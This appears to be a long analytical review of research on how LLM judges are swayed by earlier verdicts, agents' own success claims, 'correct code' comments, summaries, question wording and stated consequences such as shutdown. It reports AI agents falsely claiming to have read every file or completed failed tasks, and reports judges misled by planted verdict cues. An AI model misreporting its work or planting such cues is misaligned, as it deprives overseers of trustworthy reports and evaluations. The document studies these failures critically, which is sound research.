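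The hallucinations often look like guesses at what the reviewer had seen. One agent had to write three distinct, non-empty macros (stored sequences of keystrokes) for a text editor. The judge confirmed that the script met every stated requirement, then guessed that the reviewer had objected to two of the macros as trivial. It lowered its completeness score from 100 to 88 because the macros were not "meaningful", although the task did not require that.

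In the example of under-investigation, an agent was supposed to analyse a company database with 300,024 employees but built its own tables with 12 rows. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, counted the rows in the real tables and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. After reading a note that the work was complete, the judge made 11 tool calls, never queried the real tables and gave it 95.

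A panel of Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick assigned the categories by majority vote, with Opus breaking three-way ties. Each model read the right answer and the judge's runs with and without the note. The panel attributed 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's to over-trust. The two smaller judges' failures were more evenly spread over the three categories.

These shares cover up to eight kinds of judgment, some of which are scores for qualities, such as robustness, that have no answer key. On the pass/fail verdicts, the panel attributed only 46% of the flips to over-trust, averaged over the four judges, and 33% to hallucination.

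To check the panel, three people labelled 97 of the pass/fail flips without seeing the panel's answers. By majority, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The panel agreed with them on 74% of the flips. Most of its errors came from over-reporting hallucination, which it found in 26 flips and the people found in 9. The human labels therefore strengthen the claim that over-trust is the main failure. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the people on only 34% of the flips, about as often as guessing would, and Opus alone agreed slightly more often than the panel.

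But the categories don't allow for a chance flip or a defensible stricter reading. The museum's fiddle counts as over-trust. The case of the 200 records is much harder to defend, because the judge had counted them twice.

The two Claude judges were more likely to flip in runs where they took more turns (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23). For the other two judges, the correlation was negative. The Claude correlations don't support Brown and colleagues' conclusion that telling those judges to check more thoroughly won't fix the problem, because nobody assigned the number of turns. Harder items take more turns and may be easier to flip, and a judge may also keep checking because its findings contradict an expert.

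### Four remedies and what they cost

The researchers tried four remedies on Sonnet:

- A guard, one line in the system prompt saying that any earlier verdict may be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion.
- A checklist that made the judge work out the requirements and cite something it had observed for each one.
- A page of advice on judging, which they distilled from the judge's past runs.
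- A second pass that overturned a "fail" verdict if the verdict didn't cite a specific failure.

Each remedy can suppress helpful flips as well as harmful ones. The last column of the table combines both effects. It assumes that the judge would get 750 of 1,000 items right without a note, which is about Sonnet's rate, and that every item comes with a note that contradicts the judge's answer.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Approximate change in correct verdicts per 1,000 |
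|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | -60 |
| Guard | 5% | 12% | -8 |
| Page of advice | 8% | 13% | -28 |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% | -48 |
| Checklist | 16% | 19% | -73 |

Brown and colleagues stress that the remedies reduced helpful flips by more than harmful ones. For the guard, this is true in percentage points, with helpful flips falling by 18 points and harmful ones by 13. But the guard removed a larger share of the harmful flips (72%) than of the helpful ones (60%). The judge also started with three times as many correct verdicts as wrong ones, so more verdicts were open to harmful flips than to helpful ones. On these figures, the guard was clearly worth having, and the checklist did more harm than good.

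The paper doesn't explain why its figures for the remedies start from a harmful flip rate of 18% and a helpful one of 30%, when the full counts for Sonnet give 11% and 33%. At the rates in the full counts, Sonnet's harmful and helpful flips cancel out, so the guard would bring no overall gain.

A developer who doesn't know the threat in advance would probably write a less effective guard. The researchers wrote theirs knowing that the threat was an earlier verdict. The page of advice is supposed to name no particular cue, but in it they tell the judge that "expert already reviewed this" is not evidence.

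### Whether to hide the note

Brown and colleagues argue against leaving out earlier verdicts, although that is the obvious way to stop them from influencing the judge. They want judges to give a note credit when their own investigation confirms it, which they call calibration rather than censorship. Their main evidence is that the panel attributed 33% of the helpful flips to better investigation. In another 38%, the judge reread evidence it already had, and in the remaining 29% it simply adopted a verdict that happened to be right.

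In the best example of a helpful flip, an agent claimed that the director Ari Aster had put *Fanny and Alexander* on a published list of favourite films. The list's web page was blocked. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the work. With a note reporting failure, the judge found an archived copy of the page, saw that the film was not on the list, and failed the work.

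The note gave the judge a reason to look again, but the verdict in the note added no evidence. A request to check the list might also have prompted a second look, without suggesting an answer. Sonnet's response to such requests in the wording experiment is encouraging, but Brown and colleagues did not compare assertions with requests on pass/fail verdicts.

Their counts do allow a rough estimate of when showing a note is better than hiding it. Let h be the harmful flip rate, g the helpful flip rate, and q the share of contradicting notes that are right. Showing these notes raises accuracy if qg > (1 − q)h, or equivalently if q > h / (h + g).

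| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy when the note always contradicts the judge | Share of contradicting notes that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 62.8% | 41% |
| Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 62.3% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 67.8% | 34% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 75.1% | 25% |

In the experiment, the contradicting notes were right only when the judge was wrong, which was between 24% and 29% of the time. Hiding them would have been better for three of the judges and made almost no difference to Sonnet. A real reviewer might do much better. If a reviewer is right 80% of the time, a judge is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, then the reviewer is right in 57% of their disagreements. Showing the note would then help all four judges, if they flipped at the same rates as in the experiment. So the case for calibration is reasonable when the notes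 come from good reviewers, but weak when the notes are stale or careless.

Other researchers hide earlier verdicts from reviewers so that any agreement reflects the reviewer's own judgment. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, withholds previous scores and outcome labels from its LLM reviewers. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a clinical expert judged 100 claims without seeing the models' verdicts, to avoid anchoring. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) treats access to the conversation that produced the work, memory of earlier reviews, and subordination to the producer as separate threats to a reviewer's independence. Using a different model therefore removes none of them by itself. A company can also have two reviewers judge without seeing each other's verdicts, keep both verdicts, and send disagreements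 to a person.

In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), language models propose and run the checks, but ordinary code computes the final verdict. A check that failed or could not run counts as "not verified". After confirming all 200 records, a judge in such a system couldn't defer to an expert in its last line. It could still mark a single requirement as unmet to agree with the expert. In one of Brown's examples, the judge did this after confirming that an agent had moved all 21 files, on the grounds that some placements were "debatable".

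The note behind these results is unusually blunt. It names an expert, expresses confidence, gives no reasons and usually appears among the judge's instructions. A real reviewer would more likely point to a particular problem, which the judge could check. The closing sentence of an audit report is milder and appears in the document, so the 40% figure is a poor estimate of that sentence's effect.

### When the note comes after the verdict

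Another option is to show the judge the note only after it has decided. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested something similar on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They had the models compare 100 pairs of chatbot answers, then challenged them by expressing doubt, citing experts who disagreed, or arguing for one of the answers. The models had no tools, and the standard was human preference, so they had less to check than Brown's judges.

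Unlike Brown, Dutta and Moharir included a control. When they repeated the original prompt, 2 of 200 verdicts changed, and when they asked the judge in neutral words to reconsider, none did. Challenges in favour of the other answer reversed 49% of verdicts, and those that cited experts reversed 74%. Where human preferences were available, 64% of the reversals moved away from the human preference.

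In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer each challenge would favour without regard to the judge's verdict. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, compared with 49% in the first test, where every challenge opposed the verdict. Some drop is natural, because about half of the new challenges supported the verdict. But the share of verdicts that matched the favoured answer also fell by 1.8 points after the challenges. Together, these figures imply that the judges abandoned about 21% of their verdicts when the challenge supported them and 18% when it opposed them. It is odd that supportive challenges changed more verdicts, and the 18% is still far below the 49% in the first test. The judges may have treated any challenge as a hint that they had made a mistake. The 49% figure seems to depend heavily on the details of the test.

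In Kim and Khashabi's *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered multiple-choice questions and then read an argument for a different answer. When the argument came as a user's reply, the models adopted its answer 56.1% of the time. When the models compared it side by side with their own answer in a single prompt, they adopted it 43.6% of the time, although GPT-4o-mini adopted it more often in this setting. When the user wrote only that the answer "should be" another option, without an argument, the models switched to that option 84.5% of the time and gave up 75.7% of the answers that had been correct.

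Deciding first is therefore an unreliable defence. It seemed to help Gemma, which changed its answer less often when Kumaran and colleagues showed it its first answer. But the opposing advice in that experiment came from another model, whereas in Kim and Khashabi's it came from the user, whom chatbots learn to please.

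## Work that declares its own success

The expert in Brown's experiment had no stake in the result. A coding agent's report on its own work is less neutral, because developers train the agent to score well on that work. An LLM judge would still do well to trust such reports if they were nearly always accurate.

### Claims to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) checks such reports against a record of what agents did. The researchers designed five file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of proofs. They ran twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, Grok-4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6, 20 times on each task, though Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks. The files fitted within every model's context window, so the agents could have read them all. The researchers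 also prompted the agents to explain how they had scoped the review.

The researchers counted a file as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Even by this lenient rule, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The final reports on those 774 runs divide as follows:

| What the report said about coverage | Share of incomplete runs |
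|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the reports into these groups using the list of unread files, so it did not have to rely on the agents' claims. Among the agents, Opus 5 claimed a complete review in 59.0% of its incomplete runs and admitted in all the others that it had left files unread. Grok-4.6 made the false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but did not mention the unread files in 65.9%.

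Given these counts, a judge should give limited weight to a claim of complete review. Even if every agent that read all the files said so, the claim's likelihood ratio would be 1 / 0.528, or about 1.9. That would raise the probability that the review was complete from 32% to 47%, so the claim would still be false more often than true.

The agents that made false claims also missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that read every file. The unread files probably explain the difference, since agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), though the admission let their readers know to look again.

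These rates would overestimate those in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues chose large, nested sets of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. Still, the tasks were feasible, and nobody told the agents to hide anything.

Judges may be partly responsible for the habit. OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful during training. It later rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still claimed full coverage or hid the gap in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

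### Failed tasks with confident endings

Whether judges can catch such claims is the subject of Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). On a benchmark called tau2-bench, AI agents handle requests from simulated customers, such as changing a flight or returning an order. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the right state. Advani collected 9,876 conversations, of which 1,730 ended in failure, and sorted the failures by the agent's closing message:

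- A false success contains a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and no admission of failure.
- An honest failure contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human" and no claim of success.

False successes made up 35.6% of the failures, honest failures made up 43.5%, and the rest were ambiguous. A human check of 200 conversations confirmed 91.5% of the labels.

Under this rule, a "false success" is a failed task that the agent ends with a confident claim, and the claim itself may be true. For example, an agent that cancels the right flight but refunds the wrong amount has failed the task, but it can truthfully say "your flight has been cancelled."

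Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a judge scores each conversation for how likely it is that the agent failed. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a judge that tends to score false successes lower than real ones falls below 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so a judge that scored every false success 0.3 and every real one 0.1 would have an AUROC of 1, even though those scores rate every conversation as a probable success.

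Five judges scored about 200 false and real successes under several prompts. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65. The most informative comparison is between the full conversation and the same conversation without the agent's closing message:

| Judge | Full conversation | Closing message removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 |
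| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 |

The judges seem mostly to have missed errors in the record of what the agents did. Advani concludes instead that they fail because they take confident closing language as evidence of completion, but removing the closing message raised the average only from 0.53 to 0.56, which could easily be chance with about 100 conversations in each group. Sonnet also reached only 0.632 when the prompt included the official task specification, with a list of the actions the agent should have taken.

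The record contained usable clues. A simple classifier that Advani trained on word frequencies scored 0.924 without the closing messages, although its training examples included other conversations about the same tasks.

Advani's main evidence that closing language influences judges is that they rated false successes as more complete than honest failures, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. But these conversations also differ in what happened before the last message. An agent that ends with "I cannot" may well have stopped before changing anything, and a judge can see that in the record. The judges rated honest failures as worse even when the prompt left out the closing message or everything the agent had written. The AUROC for telling false successes from honest failures was between 0.18 and 0.30 for every judge under every prompt.

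### Two hundred failures on AppWorld

False success is more clearly defined in AppWorld, where agents do tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, then record "success" or "fail" in a database. Unit tests check the outcome, so a false success is a run that the agent marked "success" but that failed the tests. Advani used the two agent designs that sometimes recorded "fail". Of their 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agents had marked 75.8% as successes.

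The judges saw lists of the agents' calls to the apps, apparently without the recorded status. Their best AUROC was 0.537, but this doesn't show that they were inaccurate. The test compared 100 false successes with 100 honest failures and asked whether each task was complete, so the right answer was "no" all 200 times. A perfect judge would give every run the same score and get an AUROC of 0.5. The result also can't show that a claim of success misled the judges if they never saw one.

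Advani suggests that the judges mistook long sequences of calls for completed work, but nobody varied the length while keeping the rest of the record the same. False successes were shorter than honest failures on easy tasks (an average of 23 calls versus 37) but longer on hard tasks (51 versus 34). So neither benchmark separates the effect of a claim from the effects of the length and content of the action record.

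In a test in the paper's appendix, GPT-4o took 50 conversations in which the agent had failed and admitted it, and rewrote the closing messages to report success. The tool calls stayed the same. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 conversations with explicit signs of failure (24%). With so few conversations, the true rate could be from about 14% to 39%.

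The rewriting also removed a true admission. In one example, it replaced "I'm unable to process this refund" with a statement that the refund had gone through. A judge that had sensibly relied on the admission lost that information and received a false claim at the same time. A third version with no closing message would show how much the false claim added.

### A comment that reads "correct code"

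Programmers can write comments in their code, and the computer ignores these comments when it runs the program. An experimenter can therefore claim in a comment that the code is correct without changing what the code does.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues did this in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover* (2026). They took 200 right and 200 wrong solutions to beginners' programming problems in each of five languages and removed all the comments. Judges marked each solution as it stood and again with the comment "correct code" at the top. The judges had to explain their reasoning before the verdict, but they couldn't run the code. Averaged over the five languages, the comment had these effects:

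| Judge | Wrong code accepted | Right code accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.5% → 51.5% | 86.5% → 92.8% | 73.0% → 70.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.5% → 18.5% | 43.8% → 54.9% | 66.7% → 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.8% → 44.7% | 79.7% → 88.0% | 72.5% → 71.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.6% → 37.4% | 66.0% → 82.3% | 72.7% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.8% → 43.3% | 52.6% → 79.4% | 65.9% → 68.0% |
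| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9% → 34.4% | 20.9% → 54.1% | 55.5% → 59.8% |

A two-word comment raised the acceptance of wrong code by 8 to 25 percentage points. It also raised the acceptance of correct code, so overall accuracy hardly changed, and even rose for three of the judges. The comment mostly made the judges more lenient and had much less effect on their ability to tell correct code from wrong code. The added leniency helped Llama 3.1 8B, which had rejected four out of five correct solutions.

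That result depends on the even mix of right and wrong code. If most of the code a judge sees is wrong, the same leniency does far more harm than good. Someone who only wants to keep bad code out would care about the first column, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from passing about 21% of wrong solutions to 37%.

As a remedy, Moon and colleagues tried having Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases for the Python solutions and then reason through the code with them, since it couldn't run anything. With this method, the comment lowered the model's accuracy on wrong code by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7 under the ordinary prompt. In one of the paper's examples, the judge's reasoning was sound but its final verdict still agreed with the comment. Similarly, some of Kim and Flanigan's models reached the right answer in their reasoning and then gave the wrong one.

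Moon and colleagues also tried ten comments that credited the code to an expert, such as "This code has been produced by an expert developer and guarantees a correct solution." These are stronger claims than "correct code", but they changed each judge's average acceptance of wrong code by at most about two points. This suggests that the mere presence of an extra comment doesn't explain the large effect of "correct code". If the judges simply deferred to what comments claim, the stronger claims should have had the larger effect.

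My best guess is that a bare "correct code" looks like a label from a dataset or an earlier grader, while a line that praises its own author looks like a boast. If so, the experiment is better evidence about the effect of apparent labels than about the effect of claims by whoever produced the work.

### Showing the judge the agent's own message

Real agents usually end their work with a message about what they did, rather than writing "correct code" at the top. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested whether such messages make judges accept more bad work. The agents had tried to fix reported bugs in open-source software, and each attempt produced a patch (a set of changes to the code). The software's own tests determined which patches worked.

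Li used 21 versions of a coding agent and 100 bug reports, or issues, which gave 2,100 combinations of agent and issue. Each judge assessed every combination in three forms, in random order:

- The patch alone.
- The patch with the agent's own final message about it.
- The patch with a final message that the same agent had written about a different issue.

The third form checks whether any extra text from the agent has an effect, even if it has nothing to do with the patch. Li predicted that the agent's own message would raise false acceptance, which is the share of failed patches that a judge passes. The table shows what happened on about 820 failed patches, in percentage points:

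| Judge | Own message vs. patch alone | 95% interval | Own message vs. unrelated message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | -1.47 | -4.16 to +0.99 | -1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | -0.49 | -2.84 to +1.67 | +0.24 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.61 | -1.83 to +3.51 | +0.73 |

The predicted rise did not appear. After a correction for testing three judges, all three p-values were 1.0. That doesn't prove that the effect is zero, but the intervals exclude an average rise of more than about 1 point for Gemini, 1.7 for GPT-5 mini and 3.5 for GPT-6 Sol. The messages also had no clear effect on whether the judges accepted working patches.

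These are net changes, so a message could have misled a judge about some patches and helped it detect the fault in others. Gemini's results varied more between agents than chance would easily explain (p = 0.032), but Li made many such comparisons and treats this one as exploratory.

The judges did badly even without seeing a message. In the main part of the study, which covered 35 agents and 250 issues, they saw only the issue and the patch. The median false acceptance rate across agents was 66% for both Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and 40% for GPT-6 Sol. Some of those acceptances may have been right, since tests can be too strict. GPT-5.5, which had access to the maintainers' fix, disputed the test result for 23% of a sample of failed patches that most of the judges had accepted. Adjusting for such disputes lowered the judges' average false acceptance rates by only two to four percentage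 points.

The judges also accepted failed patches more often from agents that solved more issues, even when Li compared failed patches for the same issue. A capable agent's failed patch presumably looks more like a working one. Plausible code misled these judges much more than the agents' descriptions of it did, and hiding the descriptions would have done almost nothing to fix that problem.

When a judge already accepts many failed patches, a message can cause fewer additional errors, but that can't explain the whole result. GPT-6 Sol still rejected most of the failed patches, so a persuasive message could have changed many verdicts. A better explanation may be that the message gave the judge little new information. According to the prompt, a coding agent had produced the patch, and an agent that submits a patch has more or less claimed that it works. If agents report success whether or not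 their work is good, a sensible judge ignores those reports.

The result applies to a fairly narrow setting, in which the judge had a short message and a complete patch it could inspect. A judge that reads a long transcript may see dozens of claims of progress and find it much harder to work out what the agent did. Li's experiment also varied whole messages, and a final message can be a dry list of edits as well as a boast, so a strongly worded claim might have more effect than the average message.

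Li fixed the plan before requesting any verdicts, but outsiders can't confirm this because the plan is in a private repository. The code and individual verdicts are also private. The timing matters less than usual because the result contradicted the prediction, and people who rewrite a plan after seeing the data usually do so to make their prediction look right. The plan also called for a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, which stopped responding partway through. Its partial results look similar, at +0.69 points with an interval from -4.26 to +5.48.

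Judges may simply have improved since Moon and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the two experiments also differ in where the claim appears, how it is worded and whether the judge knows who made it. Putting "correct code" at the top of Li's failed patches would help show which explanation is right. If the 2026 judges ignored the label, they would have become harder to sway. If they accepted many more patches, the important difference would be between an unsigned verdict and a message that clearly comes from the agent.

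## Summaries and question wording in the evaluation pipeline

The messages in Li's experiment came from the agents under evaluation, but an evaluation pipeline can also slant a document when nobody has a stake in the result. Suppose the company with forty-page audit reports has one model condense each report, then writes a prompt with the condensed version, a question about it, and a line explaining what the verdict is for. The summary, the question, and the explanation can each change the verdict even though the supplier's results stay the same.

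### Summaries that change the sentiment

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often models change the tone of a text when they summarise it. Six models summarised 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labelled every source and every summary as positive, negative or neutral. The measure is the share of summaries whose label differs from the label of the source:

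| Model | Reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

These twelve figures average 26.42%. An earlier version of the paper reported 21.86%, and the average rose when Alessa and colleagues added Qwen and Gemma at a peer reviewer's request. None of the six models is close to a current frontier model.

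Most of the changes were milder than a reversal. The earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), lists the direction of each change for the other four models. On average, 13.9% of their summaries turned a positive or negative text into a neutral one, 6.6% turned a neutral text into a positive or negative one, and 1.5% turned positive into negative or the reverse. All three kinds of change could mislead the company's judge, since even a neutral summary of a damning audit hides the problem. But only the last two, about 8% of summaries, add a slant that the source lacked.

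Even these summaries may be accurate. In one review, a customer praises a tablet's price and apps, complains about its storage, speakers and battery, and says they are returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral. GPT-3.5's summary briefly mentions the praise, then lists the complaints and the return, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the summary negative. The negative label seems closer to what the customer thought. A peer reviewer objected that the method forces a single label on texts that mix praise and criticism, and this example supports the objection. GPT-4o-mini's labelling mistakes could also be counted as changes of sentiment. The 26.42% measures how often the labels differed, so the share of misleading summaries could be much lower.

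A summary that changes a text's tone can affect human readers. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a follow-up in which 70 people read either product reviews or summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The paper reports this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%. The researchers chose examples with extreme changes of sentiment, so an ordinary summary would presumably have a smaller effect.

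Asking for a faithful summary barely helped. Prompting Llama 3 8B to be unbiased and not to alter the sentiment changed its rate from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews and from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews. Making negative words less likely during generation lowered the rate on reviews to 13.6%, but it also raised the share of summaries that favoured the beginning of the review over the middle from 7.0% to 18.4%. Across all six models, that share was 10.12%. Favouring the beginning could be a problem for audit reports that open with an overall assessment and put the results further in, because the summary would be more likely to include the assessment than the results.

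### How labels can shift while rankings hold

In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) gave summaries to LLM judges, which Alessa and colleagues did not do. The judges assessed relevance rather than quality. To compare search engines, researchers need to know which documents are relevant to each query. Human assessors traditionally label each document from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), and an engine scores well if it puts the relevant documents near the top.

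Mohtadi and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B label documents from three public collections. The judges read either the full document or a summary of about 80 or 120 tokens that GPT-4o had written. On the newest collection, GPT-4o's labels were distributed like this:

| Label | Human assessors | GPT-4o, full document | GPT-4o, 80-token summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.3% | 21.1% | 26.1% |
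| 1 | 31.1% | 57.1% | 52.4% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 18.6% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 3.2% | 5.2% |

With summaries, GPT-4o labeled more documents irrelevant, which brought its proportions of labels closer to the humans'. But its agreement with them on individual documents didn't improve. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.493 both with and without summaries. The summaries must have corrected some labels and made others wrong.

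Having GPT-4o judge summaries instead of full documents did little harm to the ranking of search engines. Mohtadi and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of engines that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the 59 engines in the 2020 collection, the tau between the rankings based on GPT-4o's labels and human labels was 0.874 with full documents and 0.924 with 80-token summaries, which means the rankings agreed on the order of about 94% and 96% of pairs. With a different formula for scoring the engines, the tau values were almost identical (0.938 and 0.937).

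Labels can change without changing a ranking, because a ranking depends only on which engine does better. Suppose engines A, B and C find 80, 60 and 40 relevant documents. If a judge that reads summaries misses a quarter of each engine's relevant documents, the scores fall to 60, 45 and 30. All three scores are too low, but the order stays the same. If the judge missed documents mainly from A, perhaps because A finds longer documents whose summaries leave out more, A could fall behind B.

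A company that approves suppliers one at a time does not get this protection. Its judge could rank suppliers correctly on average and still wrongly reject a quarter of the good ones.

The stable rankings are also weaker evidence for summarising than they appear, because they come from collections where the summaries left out little. Mohtadi and colleagues could rank engines only on the two older collections, which consist of short passages. Summarising reduced the judge's input from 3.2 to 3.1 million tokens in one and from 4.1 to 3.8 million in the other. Documents in the newest collection are longer, averaging 363 tokens, though that is still less than a page of an audit report. Summarising cut the input there from 13.3 to 7.7 million tokens, but no engine results were available to rank.

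The smaller judge was also less reliable. Llama's ranking of the 59 engines had a tau of 0.738 with full documents, 0.599 with 80-token summaries and 0.917 with 120-token summaries. Llama labelled 54.0% of documents irrelevant when it saw the full text, 30.0% with 80-token summaries and 62.7% with 120-token summaries. Adding 40 tokens to the summary changed Llama's labels much more than replacing full documents with summaries changed GPT-4o's.

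A summary probably preserves a document's relevance more easily than its quality. A summary that makes an audit sound better than it was still shows that the audit is about a metal supplier. The prompt for the summaries also asked for facts, names and numbers and forbade opinions, so a summary should not open with "generally strong performance", although the results from Alessa and colleagues suggest that such instructions don't always work.

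### The same question asked both ways

The next step in the pipeline is the question. The company could ask "Does the supplier meet the standard?" or "Does the supplier fail to meet the standard?" Exactly one of these has the answer "yes", so a consistent judge gives opposite answers:

| "Does it meet the standard?" | "Does it fail to meet the standard?" | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Consistent: the supplier passes |
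| No | Yes | Consistent: the supplier fails |
| Yes | Yes | Contradiction, from agreeing with both questions |
| No | No | Contradiction, from rejecting both questions |

The supplier in the audit passed two of the six required checks, so the right answers are "no" and "yes". A judge with an agreement bias (a tendency to say "yes" whatever the question) could answer "yes" to both. The company would never notice, because it asks only one of the questions. It would approve the supplier if it asked the first and reject it if it asked the second.

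Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, gave such pairs of questions to 14 judges. In four tasks, the judges decided whether an answer was truthful, whether a response gave usable help toward a forbidden goal, whether a text was toxic and whether a sentence was grammatical. In the toxicity task, for example, a judge had to say whether a text was toxic and, in a separate prompt, whether it was non-toxic. The judges had to reason step by step before answering.

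Hwang and colleagues report two measures. Inconsistency is the share of question pairs in which both answers are the same. Agreement bias is the percentage of all answers that are "yes", minus 50%. Suppose a judge answers "yes" once and "no" once for 90 of 100 texts, "yes" twice for 8, and "no" twice for 2. Its inconsistency is 10%. It has said "yes" 106 times out of 200, or 53%, so its agreement bias is 3 percentage points.

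These are the results for eight of the judges:

| Judge | Inconsistency, average of four tasks | Agreement bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 5.7% | -0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | -1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | -0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.4% | -3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.5% | -18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% | +0.2 |

Chance doesn't explain these contradictions. When Hwang and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini the same question three times, its answers disagreed in only 0.8% of cases.

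The Llama judges leaned toward "yes" and the OpenAI judges toward "no". The effect of switching questions is twice the agreement bias. If Llama 3.3 70B judged suppliers as it judged these tasks, about 4.8 percentage points more suppliers would pass if it were asked whether they met the standard than if it were asked whether they failed to meet it. With GPT-5, about 2.8 points fewer would pass. Evaluators can correct for this by asking both versions of the question.

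A judge can have a small agreement bias and still be inconsistent. Llama 3.2 1B gave contradictory answers on two thirds of the pairs, but its agreement bias was small because it answered "yes" to both questions about as often as it answered "no" to both. Random answers would be contradictory on only half the pairs, so the word that reversed the question seems to have had little effect on this model's answers. Qwen2.5 14B gave contradictory answers on 70.9% of the toxicity pairs and on no more than 18% in any other task, so it may have had particular trouble with "non-toxic".

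Written reasoning did not prevent contradictions even in GPT-5. In one case, a response outlined how to set up a charity and steal from it. Asked whether the response gave concrete, usable guidance, GPT-5 answered no, because the description was too vague. Asked whether the response avoided giving such guidance, GPT-5 also answered no, because it described a specific tactic. A user who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to doubt it.

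However, "avoid" is not quite the opposite of "provide". A response that is specific in one place and vague in the rest arguably does neither, so answering "no" to both questions could be defensible. This may partly explain why GPT-5's inconsistency was highest on this task, at 10.7%, compared with 2.1% on toxicity. The two questions about the supplier can't both be correctly answered "no", because the supplier either has six passes or it doesn't.

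The questions did not state a verdict, so the difference between the answers is a framing effect. The document itself stays the same, which distinguishes this effect from those of human-written headlines and abstracts.

### What the verdict is for

The company might also tell the judge what will happen after the verdict, for instance that suppliers who fail will lose their contracts. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested sentences of this kind on judges that marked chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. They collected 1,520 responses of four types: good answers, subtly harmful ones, refusals and overtly harmful ones. Three judges saw every response under four system prompts, which makes 18,240 judgments. One prompt read only "You are a helpful AI assistant." The others added that this was an evaluation with consequences:

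- Models with consistently low scores would have to be retrained.
- Models with consistently low safety scores would be shut down permanently.
- Models with consistently high safety scores would go to millions of users.

The largest effects on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, were on the subtly harmful responses. The table shows the share that each judge called unsafe:

| Judge | No consequence | Retraining | Shutdown | Release to millions |
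|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

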